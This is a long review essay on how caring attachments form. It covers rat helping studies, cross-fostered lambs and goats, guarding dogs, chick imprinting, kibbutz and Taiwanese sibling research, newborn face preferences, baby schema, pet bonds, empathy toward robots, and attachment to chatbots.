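The replies have mostly tried to show that distress matters. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats on an anti-anxiety drug stopped freeing their cagemates but still opened the tube for chocolate, so they could still work the door. If they had wanted only company, being calmer should not have stopped them. The same paper cites an experiment in which rats let soaked companions out of a pool onto dry ground but left the door shut when the pool was empty. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues then found that rats' preference for releasing a wet rat depended on social contact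 and on an attraction to the pool itself.

By 2021, rats had been found to free trapped cagemates reliably across laboratories, but the mechanism was still debated, according to *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, found that females opened a tube more often and faster when it held a cagemate than when it was empty. This rules out the explanation that they were only playing with the door, but they could have been seeking company or acting out of concern. About 30 per cent of rats never free a cagemate. Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, found that the rats that did so had been friendlier towards the cagemate before any door had opened.

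A newer experiment gives the best evidence so far that rats don't free each other only for company, and it also casts doubt on the 2014 result. Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, used the separated version from the first day, in which the trapped rat escaped into its own part of the arena, behind a clear divider with holes in it. Five of eight rats freed a cagemate, while none of eight learned to open an empty tube. Opening the door put more distance between the two rats, so the free rat wasn't doing it to get closer.

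But four of eight also freed a stranger of the unfamiliar strain. In a second group of 56 Long-Evans rats of both sexes, 31 became openers, and the team again found no difference between cagemates and strangers of the other strain. If rats will free an unfamiliar kind when they don't have to meet it afterwards, the rats in the 2014 study may have been wary of letting a strange animal loose in their arena rather than indifferent to its distress. In that study, the pairs that fought most after release were those in which the free rat had not become an opener. On this reading, growing up with a strain affects which rats a rat welcomes as company, but its effect on whose distress matters to the rat is much less clear.

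Ruzal and colleagues mention reduced threat as a possible cause but don't reach a conclusion. Their first experiment was small enough that it could have missed a moderate bias, and its rats tested with strangers opened less consistently and got no faster with practice. They also defined openers differently, as rats that freed the other rat in at least a third of the sessions, without requiring two days in a row. They did not include fostered rats, so we don't know whether a Sprague-Dawley raised by Long-Evans rats would free its own strain from behind a divider.

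### Noticing distress and acting on it

Brain measurements give some support to the idea that rats notice an unfamiliar rat's distress without helping. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021) repeated the standard test. Six of eight rats freed their cagemates, but none of eight freed Long-Evans strangers. On the last day the team latched the tubes shut, then stained the free rats' brains for c-Fos, a marker of recent activity in nerve cells.

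The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions linked in humans with empathy for pain, were more active in tested rats than in untested ones, whichever strain was in the tube. The nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward and motivation system, was more active only when the trapped rat was a cagemate of the same strain. Its activity also correlated with how often the tested rat had opened the door on earlier days. Because the familiar strain was represented by cagemates and the unfamiliar one by strangers, this comparison can't separate the effect of strain from the effect of knowing the individual. Recordings from live rats partly separate the two. Accumbens activity rose when rats approached a trapped stranger of their own strain but not when they approached a trapped Long-Evans rat, although the team had only five sessions with Long-Evans rats.

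That pattern resembles the circuit Byrnes proposes, in which the brain first registers another's feeling and a separate, partly learned setting then determines the response. But activity in the insula doesn't prove that a rat shares another's distress.

Later studies suggest that the accumbens is less important for helping than it first appeared. In *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats*, Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) tested rats about a month old. Six of eight adolescents freed trapped rats of the unfamiliar strain, while none of sixteen adults did. Only four of thirteen adolescents freed their own cagemates, yet the adolescents' accumbens was more active with cagemates than with strangers. Its activity seems to have depended more on which rat was trapped than on whether that rat was freed. When Ruzal and colleagues suppressed the accumbens in adult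 rats, the animals kept freeing others, though those still learning the task spent less time sniffing and following the rat they had released.

Breton and colleagues conclude that the bias against unfamiliar strains develops with age. That may be so, but the adolescents freed strangers more often than cagemates, which unbiased concern doesn't easily explain. They play-fought with freed cagemates and mostly sniffed at freed strangers, so some may have opened the door out of curiosity about an unusual rat. Little other work exists to check this against. The review *In search of prosociality in rodents* found seven studies of strain or familiarity, four of which reported a difference.

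### Lambs raised by goats

Unlike the rat studies, experiments with farm animals have placed newborns with mothers of another species. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, swapped newborn lambs and kids. According to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*, goats raised 21 lambs and ewes raised 18 kids. As adults, the males preferred to spend time and mate with females of their foster mother's species, and this effect appeared irreversible. In females, the effect was weaker and reversible. The face was an important cue to attraction in both sexes, so fostering had apparently changed which faces attracted them.

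The longer report, *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), adds that the fostered animals lived in mixed groups and so had plenty of contact with their own species. Males preferred their foster mother's species even when they had grown up with another fostered animal of their own species. Familiarity alone can't explain this, because both species were familiar. The bond with the mother seems to have mattered more than contact with the other animals.

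The team later moved fostered animals into flocks of only their own species for three years. The males' preferences hardly changed. Within one or two years, the females were mating only with their own species, but they kept some interest in the company of the other species' females, so the change was less complete than the 1998 paper had suggested. Castrating males soon after birth only slightly weakened their social preference. The team suggests that sex hormones acting on the brain around birth cause the difference between the sexes.

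The animals played and groomed like the species that had raised them, but they fought, browsed, climbed and called like their own. A kid raised by a ewe directs much of its social life at sheep but still behaves in many ways like a goat. This is fairly direct evidence that upbringing can change the object of an instinct and leave much of the rest of an animal's behaviour alone. But the evidence is about whom an animal wants to be with, and the experiments did not test whether a goat raised by sheep minds more when a sheep is hurt.

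### Monkeys with dogs, and dogs with sheep

An animal can form a new attachment after its first. In *Redirection of Filial Attachments in Rhesus Monkeys* (1974), William Mason and M. D. Kenney housed dogs with young rhesus monkeys that were already attached to something else, such as their mothers, other young monkeys or cloth-covered dummies. Most were frightened of the dog at first, but they soon clung to it and came to seek it out. A lack of earlier experience with monkeys therefore doesn't explain their attachment to the dog, which was more flexible than the mating preferences of Kendrick's male sheep and goats.

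Dogs that guard livestock are a better example of an animal protecting another species, since a monkey clinging to a dog is seeking comfort rather than giving it. Charles Darwin, in his journal of the *Beagle* voyage (1839), described how farmers in what is now Uruguay took a puppy from its mother early, held a ewe for it to suckle several times a day, and made it a nest of wool in the sheep pen. They kept it away from other dogs and from the family's children. When the grown dog came to the house for meat, the house dogs chased it away, but once it was back with the flock it turned and barked, and they fled.

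Modern farmers use much the same method. Raymond and Lorna Coppinger write in *Dogs* (2001) that a pup has to live with sheep before about sixteen weeks of age if it is to treat them as companions later. Breeding also matters, since people have long selected guarding breeds that are slow to stalk and chase. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Hal Black and Jeffrey Green reported in *Navajo Use of Mixed-Breed Dogs for Management of Predators* (1985) that Navajo herders got good guardians from mongrels they raised with the flock.

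An animal can come to protect a different and much weaker species if it grows up with that species, as guarding dogs do with sheep. But the dog may bark at coyotes because they are strangers near its group, not because it cares about the sheep's welfare. A pup can accept a lamb as a companion and treat it like another puppy without learning what is good for it, so young guarding dogs sometimes injure or kill lambs by playing with them too roughly.

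### What a chick prefers before it has learned

Goslings can imprint on a boot, but work on domestic chicks by Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and Gabriel Horn suggests that imprinting doesn't depend only on what a young bird has seen. For *Interaction between Acquired Preferences and Developing Predispositions during Imprinting* (1985), they hatched chicks in the dark, then showed some a moving red box and others a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the hen. Soon afterwards the chicks' preferences reflected what they had seen. A day later their preferences had shifted towards the fowl, even among chicks that had seen only the box.

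Something unlearned therefore drew the chicks to the hen, and it took time to appear. Johnson and Horn, in *Development of Filial Preferences in Dark-Reared Chicks* (1988), traced it to the hen's head and neck. Chicks liked a jumbled model as much as a whole bird as long as the head and neck were intact. A stuffed duck, or even a polecat, which eats chickens, attracted them about as much as a fowl did.

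Horn and Brian McCabe had already found, in *Predispositions and Preferences* (1984), that damage to one region of the chick's forebrain removed the learned preference for a box but not the preference for the fowl. So the two preferences depend at least partly on different parts of the brain, and they can compete. In nature they seldom do, because the first large thing with a head and neck that a chick sees is usually its mother.

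This is the clearest evidence here for the cue account. It also shows a limit on redirection, since a chick can learn to follow a box but will be drawn back towards a hen. Fostered lambs and rats show no similar pull towards their own kind, but a pull as undiscriminating as the chick's would be unlikely to show, because sheep and goats both have heads and necks, as do both strains of rat.

### Growing up as brother and sister

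Nobody can ethically assign human babies to foster parents for an experiment, so the evidence comes from customs that happened to raise unrelated children together. Much of it concerns sex and marriage. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live together as small children later feel little sexual desire for each other. This would keep most siblings from mating, even if they couldn't detect shared genes.

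Children on many Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, grew up in small groups of the same age and slept in a children's house instead of with their parents. Joseph Shepher, in *Mate Selection among Second Generation Kibbutz Adolescents and Adults* (1971), examined records of 2,769 marriages and found none between people who had stayed in the same group throughout their first six years. Other factors also made such marriages less likely. The groups were small, husbands tend to be older than their wives, and army service introduced young people to many others at about the age when they began to look for partners. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai, in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (2009), interviewed 60 people who had grown up in this way. Many recalled being attracted to members of their group, and few described anything like aversion. These were memories from long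 before, but they make it hard to treat the absence of marriages as a measure of how group members felt about each other.

Taiwanese families provided a better test. Some adopted a baby or young girl, raised her with their son and later had the two marry. In *Sexual Attraction and Childhood Association* (1995), Arthur Wolf used household registers covering about 14,000 women and found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who had met as adults. The effect was greatest when the girl had arrived before the age of about three. Poverty or harsh treatment of adopted girls might explain a general difference between the two groups, but it explains this age pattern less well.

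A lack of sexual desire for a sibling and kindness towards them could have different causes, though. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides measured both in *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007). They asked several hundred people what favours they did for a sibling, whether they would give that sibling a kidney, and how disgusted they were by the idea of sex with them. For people who had seen their mother caring for the newborn sibling, the number of years they had lived together made little further difference. Younger siblings can't have seen an older one as a newborn, and for them, more years of living together went with more altruism and more disgust.

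The result suggests that people use at least two cues to kinship, neither of which involves comparing the other person with themselves. It rests on self-reports, and families that stay together longer may differ in other ways, such as getting on better. Kibbutz children are a useful comparison because they knew they weren't related. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel, in *Kinship on the Kibbutz* (2012), found that the longer people had lived with a peer from their group, the more altruistic they were towards that peer and the more they disliked the idea of sex with them. Both effects run in the same direction as in real siblings, but they don't answer Shor and Simchai, whose interviewees could have felt both reluctance and attraction to some degree.

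### What adoption adds

Most adoptive parents plainly love their children without kinship, pregnancy or birth, and often without any family resemblance. Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell, in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), compared families in a national survey of American first-graders. Couples with adopted children spent at least as much money and time on them as couples with biological children did. This was partly because the adoptive couples were richer and older, but they still spent about as much after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

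Adoptive parents have usually wanted a child for years, and agencies screen them, so they are far from a random sample of adults. The comparison therefore can't measure how strongly an average person would attach to an unrelated child. It does show that normal parental care can arise without relatedness and without the events that usually signal relatedness, as one would expect if Hamilton's rule describes what selection favoured rather than a calculation parents make.

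Linda van den Dries and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *Fostering Security?* (2009) and found that children adopted before their first birthday were as securely attached as other children, while those adopted later were less likely to be securely attached. Later adoptees have often spent longer in institutions or bad homes, so the gap may reflect what happened to them there more than any age limit on forming secure attachments.

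Adoption also preserves almost every cue. The baby has a human face, cries like a human and grows up to talk. If human care depends on innate detectors for babies, adoption is the easiest kind of substitution, because the child has the features those detectors respond to and lacks only the parents' genes.

### From rats to people

The spread from an individual to a kind is the part of the rat work most likely to carry over to humans. Breton and colleagues cite research in which babies raised in families of their own race preferred faces of that race, while babies in a multiracial community did not. Sandy Sangrigoli and colleagues, in *Reversibility of the Other-Race Effect in Face Recognition during Childhood* (2005), tested a small group of Korean adults whom European families had adopted between the ages of three and nine. They recognised white faces better than Asian ones, as French people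 do. Adélaïde de Heering and colleagues, in *The Role of Experience during Childhood in Shaping the Other-Race Effect* (2010), found a weaker effect in Asian children adopted by white families, who recognised both about equally well. In both species, an individual's own appearance doesn't determine which kind it treats as familiar. But recognising people's faces is very different from caring about them, and none of these face studies measured helping.

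The timing in rats matches the human evidence less well. Two weeks in a shared cage changed how adult rats treated a whole strain, whereas the sibling studies concern years of living together, and the Taiwanese effect depended on the first few years. These may be different instincts, one for sorting strangers into safe and unsafe and another for recognising family. The rat test probably bears on the first.

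People can also come to see a group as their own without living with anyone in it. Breton and colleagues note that by the age of three or four, children can favour members of a group that an experimenter has just made up. A rat can't be told that Long-Evans rats are now part of its group. The same ability lets people start or stop caring about creatures they have never met, because someone they admire has done so. We can't learn from fostering experiments on animals how far that ability extends.

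Kibbutz peers, adopted brides and adopted babies are unrelated to the people who raised them or grew up beside them, but all are human, so the human evidence doesn't cover attachment to other species. The evidence for attachment across species comes from lambs, young goats, monkeys and dogs. In each case the foster companion was another warm-blooded animal that had a face, could move about and could respond to the young animal.

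## Faces, infant features, and care for pets, dolls and machines

Researchers can test whether a companion's face, movements or responses matter most by presenting each without the others. A drawing of a face doesn't respond to anyone, a toy robot moves but presumably feels nothing, and a chatbot answers in text without a face or a body. All three can prompt what looks like the start of care. But people who care about something will also pay for it, protect it and grieve for it, and few laboratory measures test for anything close to that.

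### What newborns turn to follow

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) reported in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* that forty babies with a median age of nine minutes turned further to follow a moving drawing of a face than a scrambled face or a blank. Morton and Johnson (1991) describe a replication in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* with 24 babies in their first hour of life. An experimenter who couldn't see which pattern she was holding slowly moved each head-shaped board along an arc above the baby. On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Scrambling the features thus reduced following by 8 degrees, and removing them reduced it by a further 19.

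The preference then seems to disappear temporarily. When the same group timed how long babies looked at still patterns, fourteen five-week-olds showed no preference for the face, but ten-week-olds looked at it longest. Gradual learning would not produce a preference that is present at birth, missing at one month and back at two. Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC, which is present at birth, holds rough information about how a face is laid out and turns the baby towards anything that fits. CONLERN learns what the faces around the baby look like and, from about two months, begins to influence where the baby looks. They modelled the theory on the chick, whose unlearned attraction to a head and neck directs its imprinting.

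Other researchers have tried to explain the newborn preference without a face detector. Newborns see only coarse detail, so faces might simply be the patterns they see best. Alternatively, newborns might prefer any pattern with more in its upper half. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, reply that newborns distinguish an upright face-like pattern from the same pattern upside down, although both contain the same amount of detail. They also cite brain recordings that show no general bias towards top-heavy patterns. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, however, describes a newborn preference for top-heavy triangles that disappears by three months. Under either explanation, a few dark blobs in the right places attract a baby that has had almost no chance to learn about faces.

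CONSPEC would not pick out humans in particular, although its name comes from "conspecific". Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, suggest that three high-contrast blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth might be enough to trigger it. Babies end up attending to humans because the faces around them are human. A newborn has also never seen its own face, so it can't be comparing the pattern with that. Byrnes's guess about three dark blobs in a triangle therefore has reasonable support as an account of what attracts attention at birth.

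Raising animals that never see a face is a stronger test, but the two main attempts disagree. Yoichi Sugita, in *Face Perception in Monkeys Reared with No Exposure to Faces* (2008), kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. They still preferred pictures of human and monkey faces to pictures of objects. After a month of seeing the faces of only one of the two species, they became good at telling that species' faces apart and poor at telling the other's apart. Michael Arcaro and colleagues, in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation* (2017), found that monkeys raised without seeing faces took no special interest in them. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that such long deprivation might itself make development abnormal. This is plausible, but it would also make Sugita's result a weaker guide to normal infancy.

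Newborns can't care for others, so turning towards faces probably helps them find someone who will care for them. Face-like features can also be a sign of danger. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, eye-like patterns can make chickens freeze as they would before a predator. Something else has to determine whether the face belongs to a friend, and Byrnes proposes that later steps in his circuit do this.

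### Is there a face detector in the superior colliculus?

The usual candidate for CONSPEC's location is the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that helps control eye movements. Direct evidence about this region comes from monkeys. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 of its nerve cells, of which 216 responded to the pictures shown. The cells responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval. However, Kobylkov and Vallortigara note that cells in this region responded about equally to upright and inverted face-like patterns, so they think it premature to call the responses specific to faces.

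Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, took more care to rule out simpler explanations. They showed two macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and level of detail. Across 222 cells, a preference for faces appeared within 50 milliseconds, sooner than in the face areas of the cortex. A computer using these cells' activity distinguished faces from other things with about 80 per cent accuracy. In the same early period, it distinguished upright faces from inverted ones with only 59 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50.

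Yu and colleagues then temporarily silenced the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The colliculus almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind, which suggests that its early preference for faces depends on the cortex rather than direct input from the eye. This weakens the case for a self-contained face detector in the brainstem, particularly in newborns, whose visual cortex is immature.

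The colliculus of an adult monkey responds early and strongly to faces. Nobody has shown that it does so at birth or in human babies, and the monkeys in these experiments had seen faces all their lives. The region also responds to other objects. Bogadhi and Hafed (2023), in *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, found that its cells responded more strongly to real-life objects in general than to scrambled controls with the same brightness and detail. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, identified one group of cells that responds early to threatening faces and another that responds later to fearful ones. The response to fearful faces might contribute to sympathy, but it might equally help the monkey detect danger nearby.

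### Lorenz's baby schema

Infant features are better candidates for a cue to care, since adults, who look after babies, respond to them. In 1943 the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, a high forehead, big eyes, chubby cheeks, a small nose and mouth, short limbs and a plump body together trigger caretaking in humans. He called this set the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, a critical review, points out that he relied on observing animals and drawings and took no measurements.

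In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues digitally altered photographs of 17 babies to make one version of each with stronger infant features and one with weaker ones. The two versions differed by about two standard deviations of the normal variation between babies, so both still looked natural. In an earlier experiment, 122 students had rated the more infantile versions as cuter and had felt more motivated to look after them. Men and women agreed about which babies were cute, but the features raised women's motivation more than men's. Finding a baby cute and wanting to care for it are therefore partly separable.

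In the 2009 experiment, 16 women without children looked at the 51 pictures while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The nucleus accumbens, the reward region measured in the rats, responded more strongly to the more infantile faces. The women weren't related to the babies and had never met them, so kinship and familiarity can't explain the difference. Likeness to the women can't easily explain it either, because exaggerating infant features makes a face less like an adult's.

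The size of the effect is hard to judge. The published statistics imply that the degree of infant features accounted for about 65 per cent of the relevant variation in the accumbens response, which would be a very large effect. But Glocker and colleagues measured the response in a cluster of points they had selected because its activity varied with infant features, and this kind of selection exaggerates an effect. Accumbens activity also isn't a measure of help, as the rat experiments suggested.

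### The same features in dogs and cats

In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) altered faces of human adults, human infants, dogs, puppies, cats and kittens in the same way, making a more infantile and a less infantile version of each. They showed the two versions side by side to 50 British children aged three to six. The children looked longer at the more infantile version whatever the species, by about a third of a standard deviation (calculated from the published test). The effect came mainly from the adult faces, and Borgi and colleagues acknowledge that a baby-faced adult may just have looked odd.

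Another 32 children and 58 adults rated single faces for cuteness from 1 to 5. This table shows how much higher the average rating was for the more infantile versions:

| Faces | Gain in children's ratings | Gain in adults' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Human infants | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Adult dogs | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Puppies | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Adult cats | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Kittens | 0.3 | −0.1 |

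The gain was statistically reliable overall and averaged about 0.2 points for both children and adults, on a scale where ratings typically varied by about one point. It did not differ significantly between species, so Borgi and colleagues conclude that the features work regardless of species. But the adults' gain averaged only 0.1 for dogs and cats, against 0.4 for humans, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference.

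Species affected cuteness ratings far more than infant features did. Both groups rated adult dogs more than a point above adult humans, and slightly above human babies. Concern does not simply follow these ratings, since hardly anyone would claim to put a grown dog before an infant. Pet owners also responded more strongly to infant features than other people did. Living with animals may make people more sensitive to these features, or people who are sensitive to them may be more likely to get a pet.

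Infant features can also affect how people respond to machines. In *Isn't It Cute*, 57 people responded more positively to the fronts of cars with enlarged headlights and other babyish proportions, in both their ratings and their facial muscle activity. The response was just as strong at a second viewing. A car has almost nothing else in common with a baby, so this is good evidence that shape alone can trigger the first reaction. However, that reaction was a slight smile, and the experiment did not involve caregiving.

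### A child, a dog and their owner

Luke Stoeckel and colleagues compared mothers' attachments to their children and their dogs in *Patterns of Brain Activation when Mothers View Their Own Child and Dog* (2014). They scanned the brains of 14 women, each of whom had a young child and had owned her dog for at least two years, while the women looked at photographs of their own child and dog and of unfamiliar children and dogs. Many brain regions responded to both their own child and their own dog, including regions involved in emotion, reward and social understanding. The women also rated the pictures of their own child and their own dog as similarly pleasant and exciting.

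A region of the midbrain linked to reward and bonding, however, responded to the child but not to the dog, while the fusiform gyrus, which processes faces, responded more to the dog. Stoeckel and colleagues suggest that mothers may rely more on visual cues with an animal that can't talk. The study shows that the two attachments involve some of the same brain regions, but with 14 women and no measure of behaviour, it can't show that they are equally strong.

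Miho Nagasawa and colleagues offered a hormonal explanation in *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds* (2015). Oxytocin is a hormone that helps mothers bond with their babies. Thirty owners spent half an hour with their dogs, and those whose dogs gazed at them longest had the largest rise in oxytocin in their urine. Hand-raised wolves rarely gazed at the people who raised them, and those people showed no such rise. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 27 dogs either oxytocin or salt water through the nose. Female dogs that received oxytocin gazed at their owners more, and their owners' oxytocin also rose. Nagasawa and colleagues concluded that dogs had evolved to exploit the bonding system that links human mothers and infants.

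The evidence for this idea is uncertain. The nasal treatment worked only in females, which the theory did not predict, and hormone levels in urine are an indirect guide to what happens in the brain. In a 2016 commentary, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues questioned whether the statistics supported a loop at all. Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (2019), did not find the expected rise in either dogs or people. Gwendolyn Wirobski and colleagues, in *Life Experience Rather than Domestication Accounts for Dogs' Increased Oxytocin Release during Social Contact with Humans* (2021), compared pet dogs with hand-raised dogs and wolves that lived in packs. Their finding, stated in the title, fits the experience account better than the idea of a cue that evolved in dogs.

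Studies of evacuation and bereavement provide evidence, independent of hormones, that people really care for their pets. In *Human and Pet-Related Risk Factors for Household Evacuation Failure during a Natural Disaster* (2001), Sebastian Heath and colleagues found that households with more pets were more likely to stay behind when told to leave during a Californian flood. For *No Pets Allowed* (2026), Philip Hyland surveyed 975 British adults about bereavement. Of those who had lost a pet, 7.5 per cent met the criteria for prolonged grief disorder, a lasting and disabling form of grief. This was close to the rate after the death of a close friend and about a third of the rate after the death of a child. Among people who had lost both a pet and a person, about a fifth said that the pet's death had distressed them most.

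People make sacrifices for pets, take risks to protect them and grieve for them, so the full instinct is active at least some of the time. This is also the clearest case so far of people making sacrifices to give lasting care to a much weaker animal of another species, a kind of kindness that Decaeneus saw no evidence for. A defender of similarity can reply that a dog is a fellow mammal, bred for thousands of years to suit human tastes, and is far less different from us than a microbe is.

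### Robots and dolls that seem to suffer

In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed about forty people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur that whimpers and struggles. Participants watched one video of someone stroking the robot and another of someone choking and hitting it. The violent video produced more bodily arousal and more negative feelings, and viewers said they pitied the robot. Some participants had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, but this made no difference.

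*Investigations on Empathy towards Humans and Robots Using fMRI* (2014) reports brain scans of 14 people who watched a woman, a robot and a cardboard box being treated in similar ways. Affectionate treatment of the woman and of the robot produced similar patterns of brain activity. Responses to violent treatment differed in a way that suggested more concern for the woman.

In *Measuring Empathy for Human and Robot Hand Pain Using Electroencephalography* (2015), Yutaka Suzuki and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands. Some of the hands were about to be cut by a knife or hurt in other ways. The researchers measured a brain wave that appears some 300 milliseconds or more after a picture. Its later part was larger for painful scenes with either kind of hand. Its earlier part was larger for painful scenes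 only when the hand was human, but the difference between human and robot hands fell just short of statistical significance. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that empathy for robots starts more weakly. The result could also reflect how knives attract attention, and the robot hand was shaped like a human one.

People distinguish robots from humans more clearly in how they treat them than in their brain responses. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had twenty people give what they took to be electric shocks to a small robot that shook and begged them to stop. All twenty went up to the highest voltage. In *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interactants from Switching the Robot Off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann and colleagues tested a milder act, switching off a humanoid robot. When the robot pleaded to be left on, 13 of 43 people left it on, and the rest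 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who heard no plea. Some of the 13 felt sorry for the robot, but others said only that it had asked them not to switch it off, so politeness explains part of the result.

Longer contact has not clearly turned such reactions into care. For *A Neurocognitive Investigation of the Impact of Socializing with a Robot on Empathy for Robots* (2019), Emily Cross and colleagues sent 26 people home with a small social robot for about a week and scanned them before and after. Their brain responses and ratings showed no increase in empathy for a robot in pain, though a week may be too short. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 members of American bomb disposal teams for *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016). Some named their robots, which looked like small tracked vehicles, and felt sad or angry when one blew up, but they kept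 sending the robots towards bombs. By 2018, a Buddhist temple in Japan had held funerals for hundreds of Aibo robot dogs, after which a repair firm used their parts to mend others. The owners seem to have felt real grief, and they also accepted that the dogs would be used for parts.

Some people with dementia rock, feed and worry about baby dolls. Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran a small randomised trial with 33 care home residents, reported in *Effect of a Doll Therapy Intervention for People with Dementia Living in Long-Term Care* (2019). The dolls gave residents more pleasure but did not reduce their anxiety or agitation. Some of these residents believe the doll is a baby, so their care, however complete it looks, is little evidence of whether people can care for something they know is not a baby.

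### Chatbots without a face

Chatbots are a harder test for Byrnes's cue account because many provide no face, movement or touch, yet people still become attached to them. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed 1,506 posts from an online forum for people with AI partners in *"My Boyfriend is AI"* (2025). More posts described a relationship that grew out of ordinary use, such as help with writing, than one the user had sought. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were more common partners than apps built for companionship. Some users bought wedding rings, and some grieved when a software update changed how their partner wrote.

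Forum members are self-selected, and experiments with ordinary users give a more moderate picture. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks. People who chose to use it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though the loneliness may have come first. Voice users did not become more dependent than text users, and at low levels of use they were less dependent. If the sound of a human voice were an important trigger for attachment, voice users should have become more dependent.

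Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues instead varied the chatbot's manner in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), in which about 3,500 people talked to models adjusted to seek a relationship to different degrees. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, while signs of attachment to them grew. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest. Warm, personal language can therefore act as a cue, but people have to learn language, so the innate detectors can't respond to it directly. In Byrnes's scheme, the learned predictors would have to extend the response from faces and voices to text.

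Most of this is comfort-seeking attachment, like that of the monkeys that clung to a dog, and it doesn't show that users care how the chatbot fares. Users respond to losing a chatbot with something closer to grief. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), studied users of a companion app after the company removed its erotic features. Many felt that their companion had become someone else, and mourned it. Replika gives its companions animated faces, but ChatGPT does not. Even so, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, enough users protested that the company restored it to paying customers within days. Users were losing a comfort and a tool as well as a companion, so such a protest can be entirely self-interested.

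People much more rarely sacrifice their own interests to protect a machine. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He helped it to find a lawyer and published his conversations with it, and Google dismissed him. *Social drives 1* treats his effort as a false positive of sympathy. Whether or not that is right, he risked his job for something with no face or body. But he acted on a belief that he was prepared to argue for, so reasoning may have contributed as much as any cue.

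### Do people imagine the thing as human first?

A defender of the similarity account can reply that, in all these cases, people first imagine the thing as human-like and then care about it in proportion to the imagined likeness. People talk to dogs as they talk to babies, give robots names and imagine that a chatbot misses them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that one of the most common activities on the forum was sharing generated pictures of the user and the chatbot as a couple, in which users gave a face to a chatbot that had none.

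Some experiments support this answer. Laurel Riek and colleagues, in *How Anthropomorphism Affects Empathy toward Robots* (2009), showed 120 people film clips of mistreated robots and found more empathy for the more human-looking ones. But those robots also have more human cues, so the cue account predicts the same result. Kate Darling and colleagues avoided this problem in *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015) by using the same object throughout. They asked people to hit a small crawling robot toy with a mallet, and people hesitated longer when the experimenter had introduced it with a name and a history. A cue account that allows only for sights and sounds can't explain that. However, a story may also make the toy seem valuable or the experimenter seem fond of it, and people give up little by hesitating.

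The order of events is less favourable to the defender. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a month of using a relationship-seeking chatbot changed people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious, so seeing a mind in the machine may partly result from attachment. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had 183 people either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The more people wanted social contact, the more human-like they found the chatbot. If people see the chatbot as human-like because they want company, that imagined likeness can't be the original cause of their interest.

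Researchers would have to measure the imagined likeness separately from the care it is meant to explain, as with perceived likeness in animals. "Like me" also has to mean more than "able to feel", because anyone who pities a robot must suppose, at least for a moment, that something can go badly for it, and every account of compassion includes that step. The similarity account also claims that people feel more concern for a being that resembles them, even when they judge the suffering to be the same.

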